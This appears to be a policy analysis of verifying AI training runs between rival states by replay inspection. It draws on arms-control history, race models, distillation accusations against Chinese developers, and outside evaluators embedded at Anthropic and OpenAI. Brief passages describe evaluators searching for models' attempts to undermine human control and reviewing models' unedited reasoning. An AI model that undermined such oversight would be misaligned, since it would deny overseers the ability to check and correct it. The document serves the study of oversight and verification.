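Much of the spread comes from the choice of test. Developers can tune a model to benchmarks whose questions are public, which may be why private benchmarks show a gap about four months longer. The gap is also wider on long tasks. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a model 4.3 months older on narrow hacking skills, but only one almost seven months older on a full simulated attack. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 well below the newest leading models at hacking, while Raschka puts it only 95 days behind overall at its release.

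Differences in scores are harder to interpret than time lags. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, puts the American lead in March 2026 at less than three percentage points. The underlying ratings, 1,503 and 1,464, come from a leaderboard where users vote between pairs of answers. If the ratings follow the usual chess-style formula, users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. This slim margin does not show how long the Chinese developer would need to close it.

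Which developer is ahead can depend on the index used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model scored 55 on one index in October. One Anthropic model scored 58, and the listed models from OpenAI and Google scored 53. By that measure, Moonshot was behind Anthropic but ahead of two American developers usually counted among the leaders. How much a developer loses by disclosure therefore depends on which two parties inspect each other, and national averages can mislead.

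These lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, whereas the lead is the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did. The best proprietary score rose by about 31 points in the 93 days before 3 December. If Moonshot improves at half that speed, it will need 186 days to reach 368, so each method it could take from a replay would save it more time than the 93-day lag suggests.

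The comparisons also cover only released models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and an inspector would often see runs whose models are still private. The leader's advantage in methods may therefore be larger than the table suggests. But Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models closed, so open-weight releases may make China look further behind than it is.

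Methods also spread without inspection. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, Mansfield (1985) surveyed 100 American firms and found that rivals typically learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and learned the details of how a new one worked within about a year. The information spread through employees who changed jobs, suppliers, customers and professional meetings.

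AI developers have sometimes been faster. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the training method secret. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, and published an account of its training. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind the frontier at its release. A replay of OpenAI's run could therefore have saved DeepSeek about four months in reaching that level. It might have saved more on harder problems, since on some tests open models had not caught up with OpenAI's advance after eleven months.

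Publication can also spread a design quickly. DeepSeek described the architecture of its V3 model in December 2024, and Moonshot built Kimi K2, released in July 2025, on a very similar one. DeepSeek would have lost nothing by showing an inspector what it had already published.

Methods spread through staff moves most easily within one labour market. California courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop an employee from joining a competitor, so a company there can often hire the person who devised a rival's method, while a Chinese laboratory would find that harder. The same method is therefore likely to stay secret from a foreign rival for longer, and the leader loses more by showing it to a foreign inspector than to a domestic one. However, being located near the leaders does not guarantee quick learning. Amazon's open-weight model trails the frontier by almost twice as long as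 the one from Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory.

### The loss in months

The conditions can be combined in a simple estimate. Let *p* be the probability that inspection lets out a method that would otherwise have stayed secret, and *u* the share of its benefit that the follower can obtain. Let *T* be the number of months until the follower would have had the method working without inspection, and *h* the months it needs to get a leaked version working. The leader then loses on average

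p × u × max(0, T − h)

months of exclusive use. Suppose a method has an even chance of leaking, the follower can obtain 60% of the benefit and it needs three months to get the method working. If it would otherwise have needed ten months, the leader's expected loss is 0.5 × 0.6 × 7 = 2.1 months. If it would have needed only four, as DeepSeek roughly did with reasoning, the loss is 0.3 months, or nine days. These inputs are illustrative, but they show that a leader can greatly overestimate its disclosure cost if it counts every secret an inspector might see at full value.

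A leader with a longer lead does not always lose more from disclosure. In Gill's model of research races, disclosure closes a fixed share of the gap, so a follower gains more the further behind it is. The concept of absorptive capacity suggests that a follower further behind can use less of what it sees, so this share would shrink as the gap widens. If the share falls linearly from 100% for a follower just behind the leader to zero for one 24 months behind, a follower *D* months behind gains D(1 − D/24) months. That is 2.6 months for a follower three months behind, 5.3 at eight months, 6 at twelve and 3.3 at twenty.

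On these assumptions, a leader three to eight months ahead has more to lose from disclosure as its lead grows. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and leaves open whether it will widen or narrow. Anthropic believes that tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A leader that far ahead might have less to fear from showing its methods, because the follower would lack the experience and the chips to use them. But if AI systems took over understanding and adapting leaked methods, inexperience would no longer hold the follower back, and the developers furthest behind could again gain the most.

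## What followers want to hide

A treaty between rivals would normally open both sides' training runs to inspection, so a follower that hoped to study the leader's records would have to show its own. The argument that inspection hurts the leader more is based only on know-how, and followers have other things to hide. A follower may be weaker than its rivals believe. Its records may reveal where a stronger opponent could apply pressure, or prove that the follower copied a rival's model or bought forbidden chips. It may also have better methods than the leader in some areas, because it had to manage with fewer chips.

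The history of arms control supports this objection. In the cases Coe and Vaynman studied, states refused inspectors mainly because they feared for their security, and the refusing state was often the weaker one.

### A floor and a ceiling for monitoring

Coe and Vaynman model two states. One may arm in secret, and the other may respond with sanctions, an arms build-up of its own or war. A deal between them has to meet a *transparency requirement*: monitoring must catch cheating often enough that cheating does not pay. It also has to meet a *security requirement*: monitoring must not teach the monitoring state so much that it would do better to attack or out-arm the other than to keep the deal. Let τ be the probability that monitoring catches an attempt to arm within a given period. Transparency sets a floor, τ_min, and security sets a ceiling, τ_max. A deal with inspections is possible only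 if

τ_min ≤ τ_max.

If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no ceiling on monitoring. Coe and Vaynman prove that some deal would then always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because closer monitoring could always overcome distrust. On their account, the obstacle is that the monitoring state cannot commit to not exploiting what it learns. A state can therefore want secrecy even when it has no violation to hide. In their model, a state without a deal stays closed even though everyone knows it is arming, because openness would weaken it in a conflict.

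In replay inspection, the floor sets a minimum number of segments to replay. If a developer has falsified 5% of its segments, a verifier that replays *n* random segments catches it with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for 20 segments and 95% for 59. A data recipe that changes during a run leaks gradually as the sample grows, so a leader can protect part of it by bargaining for fewer segments. A follower gains much less from such bargaining because, if the verifier can read the log, the first segment already shows which chips the follower used and roughly how many.

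The height of the ceiling depends on which other secrets are "colocated", in Coe and Vaynman's term, with the thing under inspection. In their comparison, inspectors endanger a country more when its military owns the relevant sites and its government hides much else than when civilian firms own the sites and a free press reports on them. Computing centres can hold many such secrets, since the same chips may train a declared model one week and run military work the next.

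### Looking stronger than one is

Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces because they would have shown how little it had. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Ministers also worried about France, which Britain had promised to help defend against a German attack. France might have stopped relying on that promise once inspectors revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials similarly worried that inspections would show Japan how weak the defences of the Philippines were. The powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies and newspapers could count without inspectors.

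Britain was still one of the world's leading naval powers, so leaders can also have this kind of secret, which matters to any party whose reputation exceeds its strength. An AI follower has particular reason to want such a reputation, because customers, investors and allies prefer a developer that seems close to the front, and a treaty partner might too. A leader needs proof of a follower's restraint mainly when the follower is close behind. Suppose the leader believes its rival is four months behind, and a replay suggests twelve. The leader may decide it can safely postpone restraint, and the follower would then lose the treaty it opened its records to get. Published estimates of how far Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier mostly run from three to ten months, so a leader could misjudge the gap in this way.

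Some followers would prefer their rivals to underrate them. A Chinese developer that appeared to be catching up might provoke tighter chip controls, so it could welcome evidence of its weakness. Coe and Vaynman exclude such cases by assuming that a state has already published whatever it would gain from revealing. That assumption is too strong for AI, because a developer can announce that it trained a model cheaply but outsiders have no good way to check. A replay could prove the claim. Inspection therefore harms a follower most when its public claims are exaggerated.

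### Showing a rival where to press

Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991 is the most extreme of Coe and Vaynman's cases. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstruction happened at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam personally. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

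A follower in AI could face the same problem, because outsiders cannot tell from a refusal why a developer has refused inspection. A developer that turns inspectors away to hide a precarious chip supply may appear to be hiding a forbidden training run.

A replay inspection could show a stronger rival where a follower trains its models and which hardware it lacks. If the replay machine stands in the prover's building, the verifier learns that the building is important. Satellites can find large data centres, but they cannot easily show which of them trained the best model. The log may also show how often chips failed and the run had to restart from a saved state. If a follower's domestic chips kept failing, the leader could infer which imported parts the follower needed most and restrict those next. The United States has the means to do this, and in November 2026 it announced further limits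 on China's access to advanced chips. Leaders also have bottlenecks, but a follower usually has less power to exploit them.

Training data can reveal military uses. The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems* describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had trained systems on the output of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE (2026) gives the example of Unit 96941, the Chinese army's main cyberwarfare group, which reportedly used GPT-3.5 in this way. Those researchers published their work, so a replay would reveal little more about them, but the training data for an unpublished system would show what the army wanted it to do. American developers also have military customers to protect. Exposing military uses would do more harm to whichever side has more reason to fear an attack.

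### The Soviet refusals of 1946 and 1955

The Soviet Union twice refused American proposals for inspection while it was behind in nuclear weapons. In June 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control to the United Nations. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, the proposal would have bypassed the Soviet veto in the Security Council and denied the Soviet Union a bomb of its own. The Soviet Union responded the same month with the Gromyko Plan (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*), which would have banned the bomb first and left most questions of control for later.

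The Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan is weak evidence that followers value secrecy more. The Soviet Union was already working on the bomb it tested in 1949, and the plan's inspectors would have been there to stop that work. Revealing a violation of the rule being inspected does not count as a harm from disclosure. The Soviet Union also had major reasons to refuse that were unrelated to secrecy, above all the loss of its veto and the prospect that only Americans would know from experience how to build a bomb.

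The Soviet refusal of President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal in 1955 shows the value of secrecy more clearly, because the proposal banned no weapon and the Soviet Union therefore had no breach to conceal. *Eisenhower presents his Open Skies plan* describes a proposal for the two countries to exchange maps of all their military installations and then photograph them from the air. The American diplomat Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, recorded the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev told Eisenhower that the flights would merely let each side's intelligence services confirm the fragments they already had. Eisenhower replied to Marshal Zhukov that during the war he would have paid a great many roubles for good photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that such photographs were valuable,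 but only in wartime.

Khrushchev also complained that the plan would leave armaments as they were. The Soviet Union would have given up secrets without gaining any restraint in return, and a state would refuse such a deal even if disclosure did it only slight harm. Other evidence suggests that the harm would have been large. Soviet leaders tended to feign strength in strategic weapons when they were weak, and photographs would have exposed the pretence. According to a secret American paper from 1963, cited by Coe and Vaynman, the Soviets mainly feared revealing targets for a strike on their forces. Moscow did not object to inspectors on principle, since it accepted them in Antarctica in 1959, where they could not expose Soviet military secrets elsewhere.

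It is hard to tell from the Soviet refusals how much being behind mattered, because the Soviet Union was also far more closed than the United States. American newspapers printed much that a Soviet inspector would have wanted to know. A follower with an open society might have been less reluctant to accept inspection. The United States may also have been less willing to be inspected than it appeared, since American officials, confident that Moscow would refuse, sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves.

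The superpowers reached agreements when they could monitor each other in ways that exposed less. Satellites let each side count the other's missile silos for the SALT I agreement without entering its territory. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did need inspectors, and negotiators settled on a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles made there. Soviet political leaders had also concluded by then that their generals' secrecy protected waste and incompetence more than military power. A follower can therefore come to fear inspection less even if its rank stays the same, either because the inspection reveals less or because its leaders reconsider what they are protecting.

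### Copied models and forbidden chips

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the agencies' allegations that DeepSeek had run campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024, and that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. The agencies described fraudulent accounts and intermediaries that disguised where requests came from. They called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

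China rejected the charges. A foreign ministry spokesperson credited the country's progress to its own technological strength (quoted in Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique used worldwide and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, adds that the agencies published no evidence. The commerce ministry had already answered similar accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3 that summer, countering that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET).

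A replay could settle much of this, because the committed data batches would contain any copied answers and an American developer could compare them with its own records of its models' output. But a simple search for identical text would miss answers that had been translated. The Reuters investigation *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them and made 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model further. A few exact matches would also prove little, because the web is full of text that American models wrote, but thousands of matches with the answers sent to disguised accounts would be much stronger evidence of copying.

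A company that did not distil could use the same search to support its denial. DeepSeek became famous for a training cost of $5.6 million, a figure that the American agencies say leaves out the cost of data taken from rivals. If they are wrong, DeepSeek could use a replay to rebut them.

Distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, and a treaty that capped the size of training runs would not forbid it. Proof of it would therefore be a disclosure cost in the strict sense. The consequences could be serious, because the US Treasury Secretary has threatened to sanction Chinese companies that distil. The agencies also advise American developers to secretly give suspected distillers subtly altered answers. A training record that showed which answers a company had collected, and from which model, would help a developer find the accounts to cut off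 or mislead. For a follower that depends on distillation, the record is therefore both a vulnerability secret and a compliance secret.

Logging the chips used in a training run is riskier for Chinese developers than for American ones. American export controls bar Chinese developers from the best American chips. Renting such chips abroad may be lawful, but a log that placed a restricted chip in a Chinese data centre would give American investigators a reason to trace the supplier. China has no comparable rule that an American developer could break by using the best American chips.

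Leaders have been accused of breaking rules too. SiliconANGLE reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, found the complaints about distillation ironic because Anthropic had trained its models on huge amounts of internet text without asking permission. A replay could help authors and publishers sue a leader if the findings reached them. But a Chinese verifier could do less with that evidence than the American government could with proof of smuggling.

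### Methods born of scarcity

A developer with few chips has a strong reason to learn to use them more efficiently. If it succeeds, know-how may pass from the follower to the leader during inspections, and the claim that more passes from leader to follower may be wrong. Suppose the leader has ten units of computing power and the follower has one, and each has methods the other lacks. The table shows each developer's effective computing power, leader first, when an inspection reveals all of the inspected developer's methods to the other.

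| Exclusive methods | No inspection | Leader inspected | Follower inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's triple computing power, follower's double it | 30 to 2 | 30 to 6 | 60 to 2 |
| Leader's double computing power, follower's triple it | 20 to 3 | 20 to 6 | 60 to 3 |

The leader is far ahead in both rows. In the lower row, its lead comes entirely from its chips, and it would learn more from the follower than the follower would from it. These numbers are invented, under the assumption that every method works equally well at both scales and combines with the others. They illustrate that a developer can have the better model without having the better methods.

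An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, and credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design as well, AsiaOne reports. The published accusations cannot settle the dispute because they do not measure how much distillation matters across China's AI sector, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out. A follower has something to hide under either account, since a replay would show copied answers if the official is right and original methods if the insiders are.

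American companies find Chinese models useful, but the models' popularity is poor evidence of superior training methods, since a developer may choose an open model because it is cheap and easy to modify. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Western laboratories also use them as teacher models and sources of synthetic training data. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 69% of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1% two years earlier.

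Inspection could reveal only the methods that Chinese developers have not published, and they may have more of these if their laboratories become more secretive. The current evidence that followers have some valuable methods is stronger than the evidence that their methods are worth more than the leader's.

### Where the asymmetry reverses

CIA analysts faced a similar question in 1951, when they estimated which superpower would learn more from mutual inspections. In atomic research, they expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" because it had little intelligence on American work. They expected the United States to gain relatively more in general information, such as the state of the economy, the quality of weapons and the training of troops, because Soviet society hid so much of it. Inspections would therefore have exposed the follower's weaknesses more than the leader's, even though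 the follower would have gained more technical knowledge.

The same division applies to AI. The leader usually loses more when know-how is exposed, unless its lead comes mainly from having more chips. The follower usually loses more when vulnerability secrets are exposed if the leader is hostile and strong enough to use them, and the difference grows if the follower's society is closed or its reputation is inflated. When compliance secrets are exposed, the party that loses more is the one that the rules bind and the other side can punish. Under American export controls, that is the Chinese follower, if it broke them.

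This reversal is much weaker between two companies in the same country. A company that trails a domestic competitor doesn't have to fear that the competitor will bomb its data centres or impose export controls on it, though it might not want investors to see how far behind it is. Hostility between states makes the leader worry about the follower's progress, and it also makes the follower fear exposure.

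In the treaty example built on Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower accepted inspection once the chance of disaster per unit of time exceeded 0.29, and the leader once it exceeded 0.46. Those thresholds reflect only leaks of know-how. If sanctions and lost chip supplies cost the follower a further 18% of its profits, and the leader has no such costs, the two thresholds become equal. If they cost the follower 30%, its threshold rises to 0.63. The prediction is then reversed between 0.46 and 0.63, where the leader accepts inspection and the follower refuses.

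## Which states and firms accept inspection

The argument implies that leaders will refuse replay inspection where followers accept it. No state has yet faced that choice, so the only evidence is theory and similar choices. American arms-control policy partly supports the prediction, because the United States backed away from intrusive inspection several times in fields where its own industry was strong. The conduct of AI companies fits it less well, because Anthropic, whose model topped a public ranking in early December 2026, has opened itself to outside inspectors more than OpenAI has.

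### What a leader loses by giving warning

A leader might refuse inspection even if the inspection leaked no know-how. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a treaty under which the United States and China declare every training run above a set size in advance and let monitors check it. Both could keep developing AI, and each would have warning of what the other was about to build. Daley thinks both would want this if they expect development to continue, if neither believes that a small, temporary lead will become a lasting monopoly, and if the burden of an emergency response to a surprise would outweigh the benefit of concealment. If a large lead could become permanent, the follower might still welcome the treaty, but the leader would have no incentive to join.

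Inspection harms the leader when it warns followers that a decisive run is about to begin. They can then buy chips, rush their own runs or threaten retaliation. Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof would not prevent this harm, because it would hide the training recipe but still confirm that the run exists.

Suppose a prize worth 100 goes to whoever first completes a decisive run, and the leader has an 80% chance of being first. Without monitoring, the leader expects 80 and the follower 20. With monitoring, suppose the side that would have lost reacts in time in half of all cases, and the two then share the prize equally. The leader would expect 65 and the follower 35. The leader should refuse monitoring unless it brings other benefits worth at least 15, such as a lower risk of a reckless race. If each side had an even chance of being first, both would expect 50 with or without monitoring.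 The figures are invented, but they show how the leader's expected loss from giving warning can grow with its lead.

In a reply to *AI 2040*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan for an American-Chinese agreement, one of the people behind the plan argued that the party falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal than the party in the lead. The plan predicts that China would join because it would otherwise lose power to the United States as AI improved. *AI 2040* argues that China probably does not see its position this way. China leads in batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots, among other things, and a confident government may not accept a very intrusive agreement to escape a defeat it does not expect. The reply conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it failed to realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, or if it caught up, though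 catching up would give the United States more reason to sign.

Both arguments depend on what the two sides believe, so the prediction is most plausible when they agree on who is ahead and expect the race to have a permanent winner.

### What rivals learn about the gap

Inspection also shows rivals how far apart they are, which can make a race safer or more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states competing for a powerful and dangerous military technology. State i has a capability x_i and chooses a level of safety s_i between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a state down, so its performance in the race is k_i = x_i − s_i. Its chance of winning is

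exp(m·k_i) / (exp(m·k_i) + exp(m·k_j)),

where m, the decisiveness of the race, measures how much a small advantage counts. At m = 6, a state that is 0.1 ahead in performance wins 65% of the time, and one that is 0.5 ahead wins 95% of the time. The winner then puts the technology to use. With probability s_i this goes well, and otherwise a disaster strikes both states. A safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster 0. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − η, where η is the enmity between the two.

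Suppose both states know the gap Δ between their capabilities, and even the smallest advantage decides the race. The leader then sets its safety at Δ/η, or at 1 if the gap is larger than η. This is the most caution it can take without letting the follower overtake it. The table shows the results when enmity is strong (η = 0.9).

| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
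| 0.1 | 0.11 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 0.9 or more | 1 | 0% |

Rivals who learn each other's capabilities can relax if they are far apart, but they cut corners to win if they are close. If each state knows only its own capability, it cannot adjust to the gap. Weak states then take the greatest risks, and the danger is highest when both are weak. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness about capabilities makes the race safer overall unless the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy when m, the measure of decisiveness, reaches about 6.

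The states in this model do not choose whether to reveal their capabilities, but its formulas can be used to calculate who would gain if they did. The payoffs below are averages over the rivals a state might face, in the extreme case where any advantage decides the race, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.44, as in the plotted example. The strongest possible state expects 0.76 if capabilities stay private and 0.69 if both sides reveal them. The weakest expects 0.04 if they stay private and 0.07 if both sides reveal them. Openness makes almost no difference to a state in the middle.

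The strongest state loses from openness because a close rival learns that it is close, and the leader must then drop some of its own precautions to stay in front. In this calculation, a leader has a reason to refuse inspection and a weak follower has a reason to accept it, even if inspection leaks no training methods. However, the effect is modest, and the calculation covers only the most decisive kind of race. AI developers also already know roughly where they stand, so an inspection would mostly correct their estimates.

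Sometimes the leader would gain most from inspections. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, so the United States built its own in a hurry. By the time it learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Inspections would have exposed the Soviet bluff and spared the United States much of this effort.

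Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with the space race, where the rivals learned they were close. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority, but he then gave new priority to a delayed American satellite programme, and the United States launched its first satellite within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

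An extension of the model gives leaders another reason to want inspection. If the loser of the race also runs dangerous tests, its carelessness adds to the risk both states face. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's conduct affects that risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, only the most capable firm creates danger, so the leader can ignore a distant follower. But if weaker AI systems can also cause disasters, a leader needs proof of the follower's restraint much earlier.

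### Three American retreats

The leader in a technology has sometimes wanted more inspection than the follower. In the test-ban talks of early 1963, the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and asked for seven on-site inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical calculation. The Soviet Union was the more closed society and stood to reveal more with each visit, as the CIA had noted in 1951.

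The United States became less enthusiastic about inspection when inspectors seemed likely to arrive at American sites. In the talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the Reagan administration had demanded the right to inspect suspected sites "anywhere, anytime". By mid-1987 the Soviet Union had accepted the principle of intrusive inspection, and the United States dropped the demand. The treaty they signed that December limited inspectors to declared sites, with permanent monitoring outside one factory in each country.

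Defence contractors and intelligence agencies had good reason not to want Soviet officials choosing which American plants to enter. But the purpose of the inspections had also changed, because in July 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to give up this whole class of missiles worldwide. A total ban is easier to verify than a limit, since a single missile found anywhere proves a violation. The secrets at risk were also mainly military, so the American retreat on inspections is weak evidence that leaders refuse inspection to protect commercial know-how.

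The chemical weapons talks provide better evidence. In 1984 Vice President George Bush presented an American draft treaty in Geneva that allowed challenge inspections, which are inspections of suspected sites at very short notice. The Soviet Union accepted mandatory challenge inspections in August 1987. In 1991 the United States and several allies proposed weaker rules that let the inspected state negotiate how much the inspectors could see. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 kept challenge inspections but let the inspected state limit access.

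Chemical companies clearly influenced this outcome. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain that chemical weapons had narrow military uses, while much of the economy relied on civilian chemistry. Industry therefore pressed for limits on inspections to protect trade secrets. American security agencies also worried that a challenge inspection might bring foreigners into secret military sites unrelated to chemicals.

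The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The Senate required that no sample collected in the country be sent abroad for analysis, so foreign laboratories cannot study American companies' products. A 1998 law also lets the president refuse an inspection that threatens national security. A technological leader with a great deal of know-how to protect still accepted inspection, but it made inspection less revealing and reserved a right to refuse.

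In July 2001, the United States rejected outright a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the draft would not improve verification and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. American drug and biotechnology companies led the world in many areas and could have revealed valuable processes to foreign inspectors.

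Commercial secrecy was only part of the explanation. Daley also mentions disputes over biodefence and export controls. Biodefence research can look like weapons research, and in September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed secret American projects that inspectors might have questioned. On export controls, some developing countries wanted the protocol to ease their access to biotechnology, which the United States resisted. The American objection that inspections would not catch cheats was reasonable, since a small, hidden laboratory can grow dangerous germs. If inspection provides little assurance, even slight harm from disclosure is enough to justify refusing it.

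The European Union supported the draft even though several of its members had large drug industries, which suggests that having valuable commercial know-how was not enough to make a state refuse. Those members had less secret biodefence work to protect than the United States, and they trusted inspections to achieve more.

### Why civilian industry makes inspection harder

Vaynman and Volpe, who compared 24 kinds of weapons technology, explain such outcomes by two characteristics of the technology rather than by who is ahead. One is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The other is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, which determines how much else they will see. Agreements are hardest to reach when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widely used, because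 inspectors then need close access to sites that hold many unrelated secrets.

The United States treated anti-satellite weapons differently from missiles, although it was negotiating over both with the Soviet Union in the same years. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it, and the Soviet Union kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was civilian but could not find a good way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures from inspections could create "an unacceptable risk" for civilian as well as military activities in space. Three years later, the same administration signed the missile treaty, under which inspectors would see relatively little beyond the missiles.

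The American cases do not fully separate this explanation from the argument about leaders, because the technological leader often has the largest civilian industry, so an inspection exposes more there than in a less developed country. The United States might still have rejected the protocol if it had been behind in biotechnology but had an equally large industry.

A country with valuable industrial secrets can still accept inspection, as West Germany did. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency to spy on nuclear companies in Western countries without the bomb. West Germany eventually joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the inspections. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the risk was manageable because nuclear plants were separate from other industries and military forces. West Germany also had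 much to gain from inspections, which could reduce Moscow's incentive to attack by showing that the country was not secretly building a bomb.

AI training has both characteristics that Vaynman and Volpe associate with failure, since banned and permitted runs use the same chips, often in data centres that do much other work. Daley is slightly more hopeful, because a cluster of thousands of chips is large and uses a lot of power, which makes it easier to find than a weapons laboratory. Finding a data centre does not show what ran inside it, though, and inspectors would have to determine that by replay.

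### Inspectors inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine their work, but they control what those outsiders may publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early example. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared confidential information about how they used AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then decided which confidential details could be made public.

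That September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and calls this access the key to verifying any promise to slow down. The evaluators would look at training pipelines and processes as well as finished models, so their task would be close to a replay inspector's.

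Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR this access. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

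In August, before it had this access, METR began studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Over 11 weeks, it examined data on released and unreleased models, training computation and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). It could not freely use internal systems or unreleased models during the study. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

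Anthropic's power to redact kept the details from other developers, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, including its disagreements with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models under review was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own threshold for an early warning.

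OpenAI has been more cautious. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the resulting pilot as much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Each works on an agreed subject, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

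Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for attempts by models to undermine human control. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly what it was not allowed to do. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a six-week review of OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

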